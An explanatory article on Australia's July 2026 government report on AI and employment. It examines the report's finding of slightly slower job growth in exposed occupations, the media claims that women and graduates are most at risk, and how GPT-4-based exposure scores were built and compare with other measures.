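# Australia's July 2026 Government Report on AI and Employment: Are Women and Graduates Most at Risk?

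## What is the report, and what did it set out to measure?

On 8 July 2026, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a study by its Office of the Chief Economist. The study examines how generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, computer code and other material on request, is affecting employment in the country. Its purpose is to monitor current developments rather than forecast future ones, according to DEWR's accompanying web page, *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026).

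The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, opened her media release, DEWR's *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, by calling the report the first of its kind. That claim needs some qualification. A government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA), had already examined the whole labour market in *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), though it focused mainly on the work that AI could do, while DEWR's report focuses mainly on what has happened to jobs since. DEWR also cites two earlier research papers that looked for effects in Australian data. The new element is a government framework for checking the same indicators repeatedly.

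DEWR's economists mainly wanted to know whether employment had grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI than in other occupations since generative AI tools became public in late 2022. They compared the periods before and after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, but nothing else in the analysis is specific to ChatGPT. The employment figures come from the Labour Force Survey of the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), the national statistics agency, and run to February 2026, the latest month with a breakdown by occupation.

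The economists found no sign of broad upheaval. Unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any point in the decade before COVID-19, and the mix of occupations was changing no faster than usual. But employment grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations, by 5.6% compared with 9.5% in the least exposed. Using a statistical model, the economists estimated that employment in a clearly exposed occupation was about 2% below the level its earlier trend implied. DEWR treats this result as tentative because it weakens or disappears under some other reasonable methods. The most exposed occupations as a group still employed more people in 2026 than in 2022, so the estimate, if correct, reflects slower growth rather than a fall in employment.

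The report compares occupations because ChatGPT reached all of Australia at once, so no part of the country could serve as a control. If AI is displacing workers, employment should weaken most in the jobs where AI can do most of the work. But this comparison would miss an effect that fell equally on every occupation, which is one reason DEWR's economists also tracked economy-wide indicators such as the unemployment rate. These do not depend on any judgement about which jobs are exposed. The economists then re-ran the model with different data and assumptions to see how well its result held up.

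### What "exposed" means

An occupation's AI exposure is the extent to which AI could affect its tasks. Jobs and Skills Australia distinguishes between automation, where the technology carries out a task that a person used to do, and augmentation, where the person still does the task but with a new tool. For example, software that matches invoices to payments on its own automates part of an accounting clerk's job. When a solicitor drafts a letter with a chatbot and then corrects it, the chatbot augments the work because the solicitor is still doing the drafting.

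Most jobs contain some of each, so the agency gave every occupation two separate scores between 0 and 1, each an average over its tasks. The agency sees far more potential for augmentation than for automation. About 4% of Australian workers are in occupations with high automation exposure and 79% are in occupations with low automation exposure, while 31% are in occupations with high augmentation exposure. DEWR's economists used only the automation score, which suits a study looking for job losses, so "exposed" in their results always means that AI might take the worker's place.

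A task counts as exposed if the technology could do it, even if people keep doing it because of regulation, social norms or the value of human contact. Jobs and Skills Australia gives the example of delivering a legal judgment, a kind of communication that is technically exposed but that hardly anyone would hand to a machine. The agency also cautions that its scores offer no direct insight into wages or employment levels. A high score is a reason to watch an occupation, but separate data is needed to tell whether its jobs are disappearing.

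For its descriptive statistics, DEWR ranked the occupations by automation score and cut the list into five groups. These are some of the largest occupations in each:

| Group | Some of its largest occupations |
|---|---|
| Least-exposed fifth | Aged and disabled carers, electricians, truck drivers, child carers, commercial cleaners |
| Second least exposed | Kitchenhands, waiters, motor mechanics, shelf fillers, police |
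| Middle | Registered nurses, school teachers, chefs, solicitors, general practitioners |
| Second most exposed | Sales assistants, office managers, ICT managers, welfare support workers, university lecturers |
| Most-exposed fifth | General clerks, retail managers, software programmers, accountants, receptionists |

Office work generally ranks highest, and manual and caring work lowest. The top scores belong to smaller occupations such as keyboard operators, telemarketers and filing clerks, whose work follows predictable rules. The top group also includes software programmers and accountants, who usually hold degrees, and checkout operators, who usually do not need one.

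Each group contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies because some occupations are much larger than others. The most-exposed fifth accounted for 27.0% of all employment in February 2026. JSA estimates that only about 4% of workers are in highly automatable occupations, so most people in the "most exposed" group do jobs that the agency does not rate as highly exposed. They are in the group because their occupations score higher than most others, not because AI could do most of their work.

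### Why theory cannot settle the effect on jobs

It might seem obvious that a machine able to do part of a job will reduce the number of people doing it. Economists do not assume this, because new technology affects the demand for labour in several ways at once. DEWR relies on a framework from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, which separates three effects:

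- **Displacement:** firms use the technology for tasks that workers used to do, and need fewer workers for those tasks.
- **Productivity:** each hour of work yields more, and the growth in output that follows raises demand for people in the tasks that remain.
- **Reinstatement:** the technology gives rise to new tasks at which people are better than machines.

Bank tellers are the standard example. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) traced what happened in the United States as cash machines took over withdrawals and deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, which is displacement. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%, which is the productivity effect. Meanwhile, tellers' work shifted from counting cash towards building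 customer relationships and selling financial products, which comes closest to reinstatement.

The number of teller jobs did not fall as the machines spread. By a rough calculation, the extra branches alone made up for most of the tellers that each branch had shed (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

The strength of the productivity effect depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If they buy much more, a firm may need as many workers as before, or more. Bessen's other example is weaving. Power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98% during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth. If customers buy only a little more, the same gain in productivity means fewer hours of work. Nobody knows yet which will happen in bookkeeping or customer service.

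Teller employment did eventually fall. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary by an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, puts the turning point at around 2010, when mobile banking began to remove the need to visit a branch. Schickling thinks AI is still at the cash-machine stage and that fears of mass job loss are probably overblown. The essayist David Oks, whose argument Fortune (2026) reported, found the same history less reassuring. He argued that automating single tasks may spare a job for decades, until a new way of doing business makes the job unnecessary. Schickling and Oks agree on the mechanism but differ on how much reassurance to take from the years before teller employment fell, and the history of one occupation is not enough to settle that.

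The wider evidence is also mixed. DEWR cites research by Borland and Coelli, who found that productivity and reinstatement had consistently offset displacement in Australia. Acemoglu and Restrepo, using industry-level data, linked three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and sluggish productivity. Productivity and reinstatement can therefore offset displacement, but they are not guaranteed to do so fully.

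A small or absent effect on employment in DEWR's results could mean that few firms have adopted AI, that the tools are not yet good enough, or that AI is displacing workers while demand for other work offsets the losses. DEWR's economists acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these cases with their data.

### The predictions in the background

Because the theory leaves the outcome open, forecasts vary widely, and DEWR quotes one from each end of the range. Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate who co-wrote the framework above, told Bloomberg in October 2024 that AI would heavily affect only 5% of jobs over the following ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

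The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu's covers all jobs and refers to those "heavily affected", which is not the same as lost. Amodei's figure of one half applies only to entry-level office jobs. Both men made their forecasts in 2024 and 2025, before the AI models of 2026 existed. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and Acemoglu's to 2034, so Australian data ending in February 2026 can show that nothing on the scale of Amodei's warning had happened by then, but they cannot show which forecast will be closer.

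### What DEWR left out

DEWR's economists examined the number of people employed, the hours they worked and the jobs employers advertised, with unemployment and similar indicators as a check. They made no forecast of their own. The study does not cover wages, productivity, job quality, the intensity of work, workplace surveillance or changes in the skills that jobs require. A clerk who kept her job but now handles twice as many files under closer monitoring would therefore be counted as unaffected. DEWR reasons that pay adjusts slowly, so any effect would probably take longer to appear in wages than in employment, and it lists wages as a possible subject for future work.

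Perhaps the most important gap is that the study has no data on which firms use AI or plan to. The economists could see that employment grew more slowly in some occupations, but not whether the employers had adopted AI. Evidence from businesses is only starting to arrive. In August 2026, 4% of them reported that AI had reduced their vacancies, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026).

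DEWR intends to update its results every quarter, but expected no update before late 2026. The ABS was changing its survey and replacing the occupation classification that the analysis depends on, so DEWR will have to convert its exposure scores to the new categories before it can continue the series.

The study also gives separate results for only one demographic group, young people. DEWR reasoned that inexperienced workers may be easier to replace within an occupation, because AI is better at book learning than at the know-how people pick up on the job. Women, by contrast, are more exposed because of the occupations they work in, so the department expected any effect on them to follow from what happens to those occupations. The survey sample is also too small to show detailed employment trends by occupation and personal characteristics together. The department therefore published the share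 of women in each exposure group, but no estimate of how women's employment has changed since ChatGPT's release.

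## Does the report say that women and graduates are most at risk?

No, but DEWR's economists found that women and graduates make up a larger share of workers in the occupations most exposed to automation than in the least exposed ones. They did not rank groups of workers by their chance of losing a job or estimate how many jobs women or graduates had lost to AI. Some news outlets presented the finding as a ranking of risk, while others covering the report did not mention women.

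### How news outlets reported it

The boldest version of this claim is Global Government Forum's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk* (2026), published on 23 July by the outlet, a news site about government. The full headline continues "of losing jobs to AI". The article's first sentence is more cautious, placing "occupations typically held by women and university graduates" in the group "among those most at risk". The headline applies the risk to the people in those occupations and omits "among". The article later quotes DEWR's explanation that women are susceptible because they disproportionately work in exposed occupations, but leaves out the end of the sentence, "not because they are inherently more susceptible".

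The Daily Aus ran a similar headline, *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*. The article opened by saying the government had found that "those most likely to have their jobs automated" were women and university graduates. But it then reported no evidence of widespread job losses, and later accurately described the finding that women and people with degrees are more likely to hold jobs exposed to AI.

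Other outlets led with the lack of upheaval. The regulatory news service MLex published a summary, *Australian report finds no broad AI-disruption to jobs market* (2026), on the day the report came out. ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers, opened its article in its magazine *Information Age* with DEWR's finding of "no evidence to date of broad labour market upheaval". Neither piece mentions women. McNamara (2026), in *Replacement or expansion* for the trade publication HR Leader, called the picture reassuring, "at least for now".

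The government's own publicity was closer to this second group. None of the five key points on DEWR's web page mentions women or graduates. The minister's media release describes young people and graduates as "often seen as most at risk from automation", but reports that job growth for both had held up. On graduates, the release therefore gives the opposite impression from the Global Government Forum headline.

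Part of the confusion comes from the word "graduates", which suggests people who have just left university. DEWR's figures on who works in exposed occupations include everyone with a bachelor degree or higher, such as a 60-year-old accountant. Its figures on how graduates have fared since ChatGPT's release mainly cover those aged 20 to 24.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim rests on one table of workers' characteristics. DEWR's economists listed the sex, education, age and migrant status of workers in each of the five exposure groups, averaged over the four quarters to November 2025. They gave the percentage of men, so the figures for women below are the remainder.

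| Group | Women | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Least-exposed fifth | 30.5% | 14.9% |
| Second least exposed | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Middle | 52.4% | 58.0% |
| Second most exposed | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Most-exposed fifth | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| All workers | 48.1% | 38.6% |

In the table's title, DEWR correctly states that women and graduates are more common in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. But this comparison leaves out the three groups of occupations in between, which matters a lot for graduates.

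Graduates are most concentrated in the middle exposure group, which includes nurses, teachers and solicitors, and they make up 58.0% of its workers. They make up 43.7% of the most-exposed fifth, only about five percentage points above their share of all workers. The gap between the most-exposed and least-exposed fifths is large mainly because few graduates work in the least-exposed fifth, which consists mostly of manual and caring jobs. These rankings depend on how researchers measure exposure, and some other measures rank professional jobs as more exposed.

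The rest of the education data makes the headline look even odder. People who left education at or before Year 12, the final year of school, are represented almost in proportion, at 29.7% of the most-exposed fifth and 30.9% of all workers. People with vocational qualifications, such as trade certificates and diplomas, are the group clearly underrepresented among the most exposed. They make up 23.4% of the most-exposed fifth but 41.4% of the least-exposed fifth.

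The claim about women has more support. Women make up a larger share of the most-exposed fifth than of any other group, and their share is above average in each of the three most exposed groups. But the table reflects men's predominance in manual work at least as much as women's presence in offices, because the imbalance is larger in the least-exposed fifth. Women's share of that fifth is almost 18 percentage points below their share of all workers, while their share of the most-exposed fifth is about 8 points above it.

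### How likely is a woman or a graduate to work in an exposed occupation?

The 56.3% figure means that more than half of the workers in the most-exposed fifth are women, not that more than half of women work in highly exposed jobs. Calculating the share of women who work in that fifth also requires its share of all employment, which is 27.0%.

It helps to imagine 1,000 typical Australian workers. Of these, 481 are women and 519 are men, and 270 of the 1,000 work in the most-exposed fifth. Women hold 56.3% of those 270 jobs, or about 152. So 152 of the 481 women, roughly 32%, work in the most-exposed fifth. The same method works for the other groups:

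| Workers | Number per 1,000 | Number in the most-exposed fifth | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 481 | 270 × 0.563 ≈ 152 | 152 ÷ 481 ≈ 32% |
| Men | 519 | 270 × 0.437 ≈ 118 | 118 ÷ 519 ≈ 23% |
| Graduates | 386 | 270 × 0.437 ≈ 118 | 118 ÷ 386 ≈ 31% |
| Non-graduates | 614 | 270 × 0.563 ≈ 152 | 152 ÷ 614 ≈ 25% |

The numbers 118 and 152 each appear twice because men and graduates happen to make up the same share of the group. These results are approximate because DEWR rounded the inputs, which also cover slightly different periods. The employment share is for February 2026, while the workers' characteristics are averages for the year to November 2025.

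Women are therefore about 1.4 times as likely as men to work in the most-exposed fifth, though about two-thirds of employed women work elsewhere. The difference between graduates and non-graduates is smaller, at about six percentage points. The middle group holds 21.4% of employment and, by the same arithmetic, about 32% of graduates, slightly more than the most-exposed group.

The contrast between the sexes is sharper in the jobs that AI is least able to automate. DEWR puts the least-exposed fifth's share of employment at about 19.6%, which is 7.4 percentage points below the most-exposed fifth's share. On that basis, roughly 26% of men work in the least-exposed occupations, compared with 12% of women.

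### From exposure to job loss

Suppose, then, that women are over-represented in exposed occupations. For it to follow that women are most at risk of losing their jobs, several other things would also have to be true:

1. AI can do much of the work in these occupations. Most people in the top group do jobs that JSA does not rate as highly exposed, and DEWR's table gives no breakdown by sex for the few who do.
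2. Employers are using AI for the tasks it can do. DEWR had no data on which firms had adopted it.
3. The use of AI leaves fewer jobs, after counting any new demand it creates. Employment in the most-exposed fifth has grown since 2022, and DEWR's estimate of a small shortfall against trend is tentative.
4. The shortfall takes the form of people losing jobs they already have. DEWR's economists note that when conditions change, employers tend to adjust hiring more than they dismiss existing staff. In that case, the cost would fall largely on people looking for work, who may be a different mix from the people now in the occupation.
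5. The losses fall on the women in the group at least in proportion to their numbers. DEWR did not report employment by sex within the exposure groups.
6. No other group of workers faces a greater risk. DEWR made no such comparison.

The fifth condition could matter a good deal, because the most-exposed fifth is a very mixed group. *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate*, an article on Women's Agenda, a news site for Australian women, lists the share of women in each of the group's ten largest occupations. Women are 95% of receptionists, 84% of general clerks and 81% of accounting clerks, but 52% of accountants and 17% of software programmers. Employment of software programmers rose by 25% over the period, or about 40,000 people. That growth raises the group's average, so the mostly female occupations in it may well have grown by less than the group's 5.6%. The group total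 is therefore not a good measure of how women have fared, and their position could be worse than it suggests.

Being over-represented in exposed occupations does not necessarily put a group at greater risk of losing jobs. In the table, people aged 15 to 24 are 11.4% of the most-exposed fifth but 15.3% of all workers, so only about 20% of them work there, compared with about 28% of people aged 25 and over. If over-representation alone determined risk, older workers would be at greater risk than young ones, by almost as wide a margin as women over men. DEWR's economists think the opposite, because they expect inexperienced workers to be easier to replace whatever their occupation.

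For women, by contrast, DEWR expected any effect to follow from their occupations, so it did a separate analysis only for young people. It assumed, for example, that a male receptionist is as exposed as a female one. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Women could be affected more than men in the same occupation if, for example, employers cut part-time roles first. Women's Agenda raised a similar worry about workers who cannot always be present in an office. DEWR's data cannot show whether such an effect exists.

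### What about women who are graduates?

DEWR's table breaks down sex and education separately, so it cannot show that female graduates face a double risk, though a headline about "women and graduates" can also suggest that they do.

The table does not show how many people in the most-exposed fifth are both women and graduates. Women are 56.3% of the group and graduates are 43.7%, so female graduates could make up anywhere from none of the group, if every graduate were a man, to 43.7% of it, if every graduate were a woman. Neither extreme is realistic, given that women are about half of accountants.

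American data suggests that the missing combination could change the story. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, set out the figures for the news site Axios. Pew had scored 480 occupations on a scale from 0 to 3.5 and compared employment in 2017–2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. These are the estimated changes in employment associated with each extra point of exposure:

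| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including two-year degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

The rows above the bottom one show a marked decline in employment among women without degrees and no clear change among women with degrees. The bottom row doesn't show this difference, and on its own it suggests that exposure made almost no difference to women's employment. If Australia followed the same pattern, the concern would be women without degrees rather than "women and graduates".

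There are good reasons not to assume that the report says this. Pew's scores count both tasks that AI can do and tasks it can help with, so they are not equivalent to the automation scores DEWR used. The analysis does not establish that AI caused the changes. Men and women without degrees also tend to work in different occupations, so the gap between them may reflect other changes in trucking, construction or reception work.

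DEWR hopes to fill this gap. Its possible future work includes using administrative records, such as the payroll data that employers send to the Australian Taxation Office, to break occupations down by workers' characteristics. These records cover far more people than a survey sample and could show, for instance, whether female clerks without degrees are leaving employment faster than before.

### A fairer wording

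Most readers will take "most at risk of losing jobs" as a statement about how likely people are to be out of work, which DEWR neither measured for women nor forecast for anyone. The headlines can be defended if "at risk" means "exposed", because women are more exposed than men, and graduates slightly more exposed than non-graduates. Women's Agenda argued that data ending in February 2026 misses much of the recent spread of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step work such as invoice matching with little supervision. That is a sound reason not to take much comfort from DEWR's results.

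Women and, to a lesser extent, graduates are over-represented in the fifth of occupations with the most potential for automation by AI. Employment in those occupations has grown since late 2022, but more slowly than in others, possibly in part because of AI. DEWR has not measured whether the women or graduates working in them have fared worse than their colleagues.

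## How is an occupation's exposure to AI scored?

DEWR's findings on exposed occupations, including how many women and graduates work in them, depend on the automation score that JSA gave each occupation. JSA staff asked GPT-4, an AI model that OpenAI released in 2023, how far AI could automate each task in an occupation, and then averaged the answers. They did not observe AI doing any of the work. Researchers using other methods mostly agree that clerical work is highly exposed, but they disagree much more about professional work, so the claim about graduates is less secure than the claim about women.

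### From a list of tasks to a score

JSA scored each occupation in four steps:

1. Its staff took the occupation's tasks from ANZSCO, the standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand.
2. They gave GPT-4 one task at a time, along with the name of the occupation, and asked for a score from 0 to 1 for its potential automation.
3. They asked separately for a score from 0 to 1 for the task's potential augmentation.
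4. They averaged each set of scores across all the tasks.

Models like GPT-4 can give different answers to the same question. To limit this, JSA lowered the setting that controls randomness and required each answer to be a number with a brief justification.

Child care centre managers, for example, have eight tasks in the classification. GPT-4 gave seven of them, such as supervising carers and liaising with parents, automation scores of 0.2 or 0.3. It gave "maintaining records and accounts for the centre" 0.7. The average automation score is 0.31, which JSA classes as low. The average augmentation score is 0.65.

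Occupations' automation scores range from 0.10 to 0.81, according to DEWR. JSA designed the scores to compare occupations. A score of 0.5 does not mean that AI could do half the job or save half the time.

The averaging step treats every task as equally important. To see what difference this can make, consider a bookkeeper with six tasks. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Task | Automation score | Share of working time |
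|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices and receipts | 0.8 | 40% |
| Matching bank statements to the accounts | 0.7 | 25% |
| Preparing the payroll | 0.6 | 15% |
| Phoning customers about late payments | 0.4 | 10% |
| Advising the owner on cash flow | 0.3 | 5% |
| Training new staff | 0.2 | 5% |

Under JSA's method, the bookkeeper scores (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0.50. Weighting each task by the time it takes would raise the score to 0.65, because the bookkeeper spends most of the day on the tasks AI could do most easily.

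JSA tested equal weighting by instead weighting tasks with data on working time, and found no considerable differences in the scores. Equal weighting therefore probably doesn't distort the overall ranking much, though it could still misplace particular occupations. Time is also an imperfect guide to a task's importance. JSA gives the example of a surgeon, whose job could get a low augmentation score even if AI transformed surgery, because surgery is only one of the job's listed tasks.

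The task lists are also old. JSA used a 2013 version of the classification because most Australian labour market data still follows it, so the scores don't reflect any later changes in what people do at work.

### Where the method came from

JSA's approach goes back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an American study from the months after ChatGPT's release. The study counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task took without lowering the quality. In its main measure, a task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed additional software and 0 otherwise.

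The team had people and GPT-4 apply these rules to tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% in occupations where at least half were. But they did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, so a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast could have the same exposure as a typist whose employer no longer needs her.

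Later in 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adapted the idea to automation. They asked GPT-4 to score tasks in the international classification of occupations from 0 (AI cannot automate the task) to 1 (AI can do it without a human). Within each occupation, they took a high average score with little spread as a sign of automation, and a low average with a wide spread as a sign of augmentation, because AI could take over some tasks but people would still be needed for the rest. They called the occupations in between "the big unknown".

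JSA made two main changes to the ILO's method. It used Australian task lists, and it asked GPT-4 about augmentation directly instead of inferring it from the spread of automation scores.

The ILO has since revised its method substantially. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, began with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's more detailed classification. They surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland, who scored a sample of 2,861 tasks from their own broad occupational groups. Experts then reviewed 608 of these and changed many of the scores. For example, they cut the workers' average score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05, because generative AI cannot handle a torch, and raised the score for drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.

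Two AI models then proposed a compromise between the workers' and experts' scores. The researchers used the results as examples for a model that scored the remaining tasks. They also replaced the old categories, including "the big unknown", with four levels of increasing exposure.

Clerical occupations remained the most exposed after the revision, but scores rose for some highly digitised professional and technical jobs. DEWR's results rely on JSA's scores, which still follow the 2023 method and don't include the survey of workers or the expert review. JSA has said that a future study may add information from Australian workers.

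### What JSA concluded about automation and augmentation

The main conclusion of JSA's 2025 study, *Our Gen AI Transition*, was that generative AI is more likely to augment people's work than replace it. The potential for automation was concentrated in routine roles.

DEWR shows how concentrated it is by sorting occupations into four types. Work is routine if it follows predictable rules, and cognitive if it is mainly mental rather than physical. These are the average automation scores:

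| Type of work | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Receptionists, keyboard operators | 0.56 |
| Non-routine cognitive | Managers, economists | 0.39 |
| Non-routine manual | Cooks, sportspersons | 0.26 |
| Routine manual | Plumbers, forklift drivers | 0.23 |

Predictability seems to make a large difference to exposure scores in office work but not in manual work, where predictable and unpredictable jobs both score low. Generative AI produces text, code and images, so it is little help with physical tasks such as clearing a blocked drain, even when they are predictable.

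The concentration in clerical work also explains much of the difference in automation exposure between women and men. Using the 2021 Census, JSA calculated an average automation score of 0.41 for women and 0.34 for men. About 7% of women were in occupations with high automation exposure, compared with 1% of men. Average augmentation scores were almost the same, at 0.64 for women and 0.62 for men.

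The conclusion that augmentation outweighs automation is less reliable than the contrast between clerical and manual work. It depends on comparing GPT-4's answers to two different questions, and the model may not have used the same scale for both. JSA's instructions defined augmentation but not automation. They limited augmentation to improvements in productivity or quality "without reducing the amount of labour required", but an employer whose staff work faster with AI may still decide to hire fewer of them.

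JSA's own simulations allow for this. JSA fed the scores into a model of the Australian economy and tried three patterns of AI adoption. In each one, employment growth fell below its baseline for a time and later rose above it. In the scenario where augmentation spread first, it displaced some labour before automation had much effect. JSA presents these results as illustrations rather than forecasts. They rest on strong assumptions, including that AI costs nothing and that firms use it to its full potential by 2050.

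### Two other ways to measure exposure

DEWR compared JSA's scores with two American measures. Felten, Raj and Seamans published the older one, the AI Occupational Exposure score (AIOE), in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It treats an occupation as a collection of human abilities rather than tasks. The researchers used an online survey to judge how closely 52 abilities related to each of ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities closely related to these applications.

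JSA originally considered using this measure, which was common in earlier Australian work, but decided against it, objecting that it does not separate automation from augmentation and may exaggerate the exposure of jobs that depend on language. Judges and barristers, for example, score higher than legal and court clerks. AI may be relevant to much of a barrister's work, but this does not make a barrister easier to replace than a clerk.

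The newer measure, "observed exposure", comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory, started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as possible for AI. They then checked which of these tasks people were using Claude for at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. The researchers then averaged the results for each occupation, counting tasks more heavily if workers spend more time on them.

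Actual use was far below potential. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%. Some of the gap may be due to legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the results. Anthropic's example is authorising repeat prescriptions, which AI could in theory speed up but which its researchers had not seen Claude do.

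These are the five most exposed occupations under each measure, after DEWR converted the American scores to Australian occupations:

| Measure | Occupations, from the most exposed down |
|---|---|
| JSA | Keyboard operators; telemarketers; filing clerks; human resource clerks; call centre workers |
| AIOE | Actuaries, mathematicians and statisticians; purchasing and logistics clerks; accountants; auditors, company secretaries and treasurers; psychologists |
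| Anthropic | Call centre workers; keyboard operators; sales representatives; software programmers; ICT support technicians |

The conversion was incomplete. Of the 355 occupations in DEWR's analysis, 88 had no AIOE score and 91 had no Anthropic score.

Each measure has limitations. Anthropic's is the only one based on real use, but it covers a single company's product and would miss a bank that automates its call centre with a competitor's model. It also gives more than half of all occupations a score of zero, so it cannot rank them against each other. The scores are also built partly from theoretical exposure, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, does not accept hybrid scores of this kind as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

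### Why the choice matters for graduates

Whether graduates appear to be among the most exposed workers depends heavily on the measure. Four of the top five entries in the AIOE ranking are professions that usually require a degree, compared with none of JSA's top five. Someone could reasonably conclude from the AIOE ranking alone that graduates are the most exposed, but not that AI is about to replace them, because AIOE does not measure replacement.

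The two measures' scores differ widely for some professions. In a comparison that JSA published, university lecturers scored 90 out of 100 on Felten's measure and 43 on JSA's, while judicial and legal professionals scored 92 and 34. Filing clerks scored lower on Felten's measure (55) than on JSA's (76). Telemarketers scored very high on both.

Educated workers also tend to score higher on other measures that combine automation and augmentation. Eloundou and colleagues divided American jobs into five levels by how much education, experience and training they require. At the second-highest level, 34.5% of workers were in occupations with an exposure score above one half, compared with 6.1% at the second-lowest level.

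DEWR's table of workers' characteristics uses JSA's scores, which is why graduates are only slightly over-represented in its most-exposed fifth. With AIOE, their share would probably be higher. JSA's measure is better suited to studying job losses because JSA at least tried to isolate automation. But the choice of scores also affects DEWR's employment results, since its estimate of slower employment growth is statistically significant only with JSA's scores.

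### Can an AI model judge what AI can do?

GPT-4 produced a plausible judgement from a short description of a task, as a well-read person might. It had no special information about its own abilities, let alone those of later models. JSA acknowledges that its judgements were probably optimistic about the technology and left out practical obstacles.

The ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of their instructions, it assigned the same label to only 76% of tasks in their main comparison. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 66% of tasks. Their ratings were closer once the researchers averaged them by occupation, because some of the errors cancelled out. Averaging reduces error in JSA's scores too, but less for occupations with only a few tasks.

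Scores can also depend on which model is used. Before surveying any workers, Gmyrek and colleagues had three models score the Polish tasks. All three rated clerical work as highly exposed, but they differed in important ways on other groups, and the researchers could not tell which one to follow. Later, when two models were first given the workers' and experts' scores for each task, their answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 is a perfect match). JSA gave GPT-4 no such reference points, which is a good reason to trust its scores for clerks more than its scores for, say, solicitors.

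More recent research has reached similar results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compared three models across 894 American occupations and found that the choice of model changed the level of exposure but not its broad relationship with other measures. Some researchers now try to address the problem openly. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British jobs, collected scores from several commercial models and reflected the disagreement among them in its final estimates. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) gives the model survey data and news passages about each task, and includes the full instructions given to the model so that other researchers can criticise them.

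JSA checked its scores against the website Will Robots Take My Job, where people give their opinion on whether robots could replace an occupation, but the check was weak. The correlation was 0.25, which is low, though better than the −0.125 for Felten's measure. Opinions about robots are also a poor benchmark for generative AI. A more convincing test would be whether firms automate the tasks that GPT-4 rated highly, but Australia does not yet have the data for that.

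### Does it matter that the scores are ageing?

GPT-4 is several generations old, and the AI abilities it judged are just as dated. The whole field has this problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review, notes that the widely cited scores from Eloundou and colleagues describe what language models could do in early 2023, and that researchers who reuse the scores often overlook this limitation. Even Anthropic's measure depends on those ratings. It gives no weight to tasks rated as beyond AI in early 2023, even if people have since begun using Claude for them. Such tasks make up about 3% of the use that Anthropic recorded.

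DEWR's economists reasonably reply that outdated scores are a problem only if AI has improved more for some kinds of work than for others, changing the ranking of occupations. If every occupation had become more exposed by the same amount, the most-exposed fifth would contain the same occupations as before.

This is correct for the five exposure groups, which depend only on the ranking. But an unchanged ranking isn't quite enough for DEWR's statistical model, which uses the scores themselves and assumes that any effect on employment is proportional to them. Suppose three occupations have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and newer AI raises them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The order is the same, but the middle occupation has gone from average to well above average, so the model would predict a larger effect on its employment.

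Progress has probably also been uneven. In the ILO's revision, scores for 364 of 3,265 tasks, or about 11%, differed from the 2023 version by more than a quarter. Some of these differences come from the new method rather than better AI, but Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the higher scores for digitised occupations to AI's growing ability to do specialised professional and technical tasks.

Software is the clearest case. GPT-4 could write short pieces of code when JSA used it, whereas the coding agents of 2026 can write, run and correct whole programs with much less supervision. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any American occupation in Anthropic's study, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero. DEWR's reply doesn't hold when improvement is this uneven across fields.

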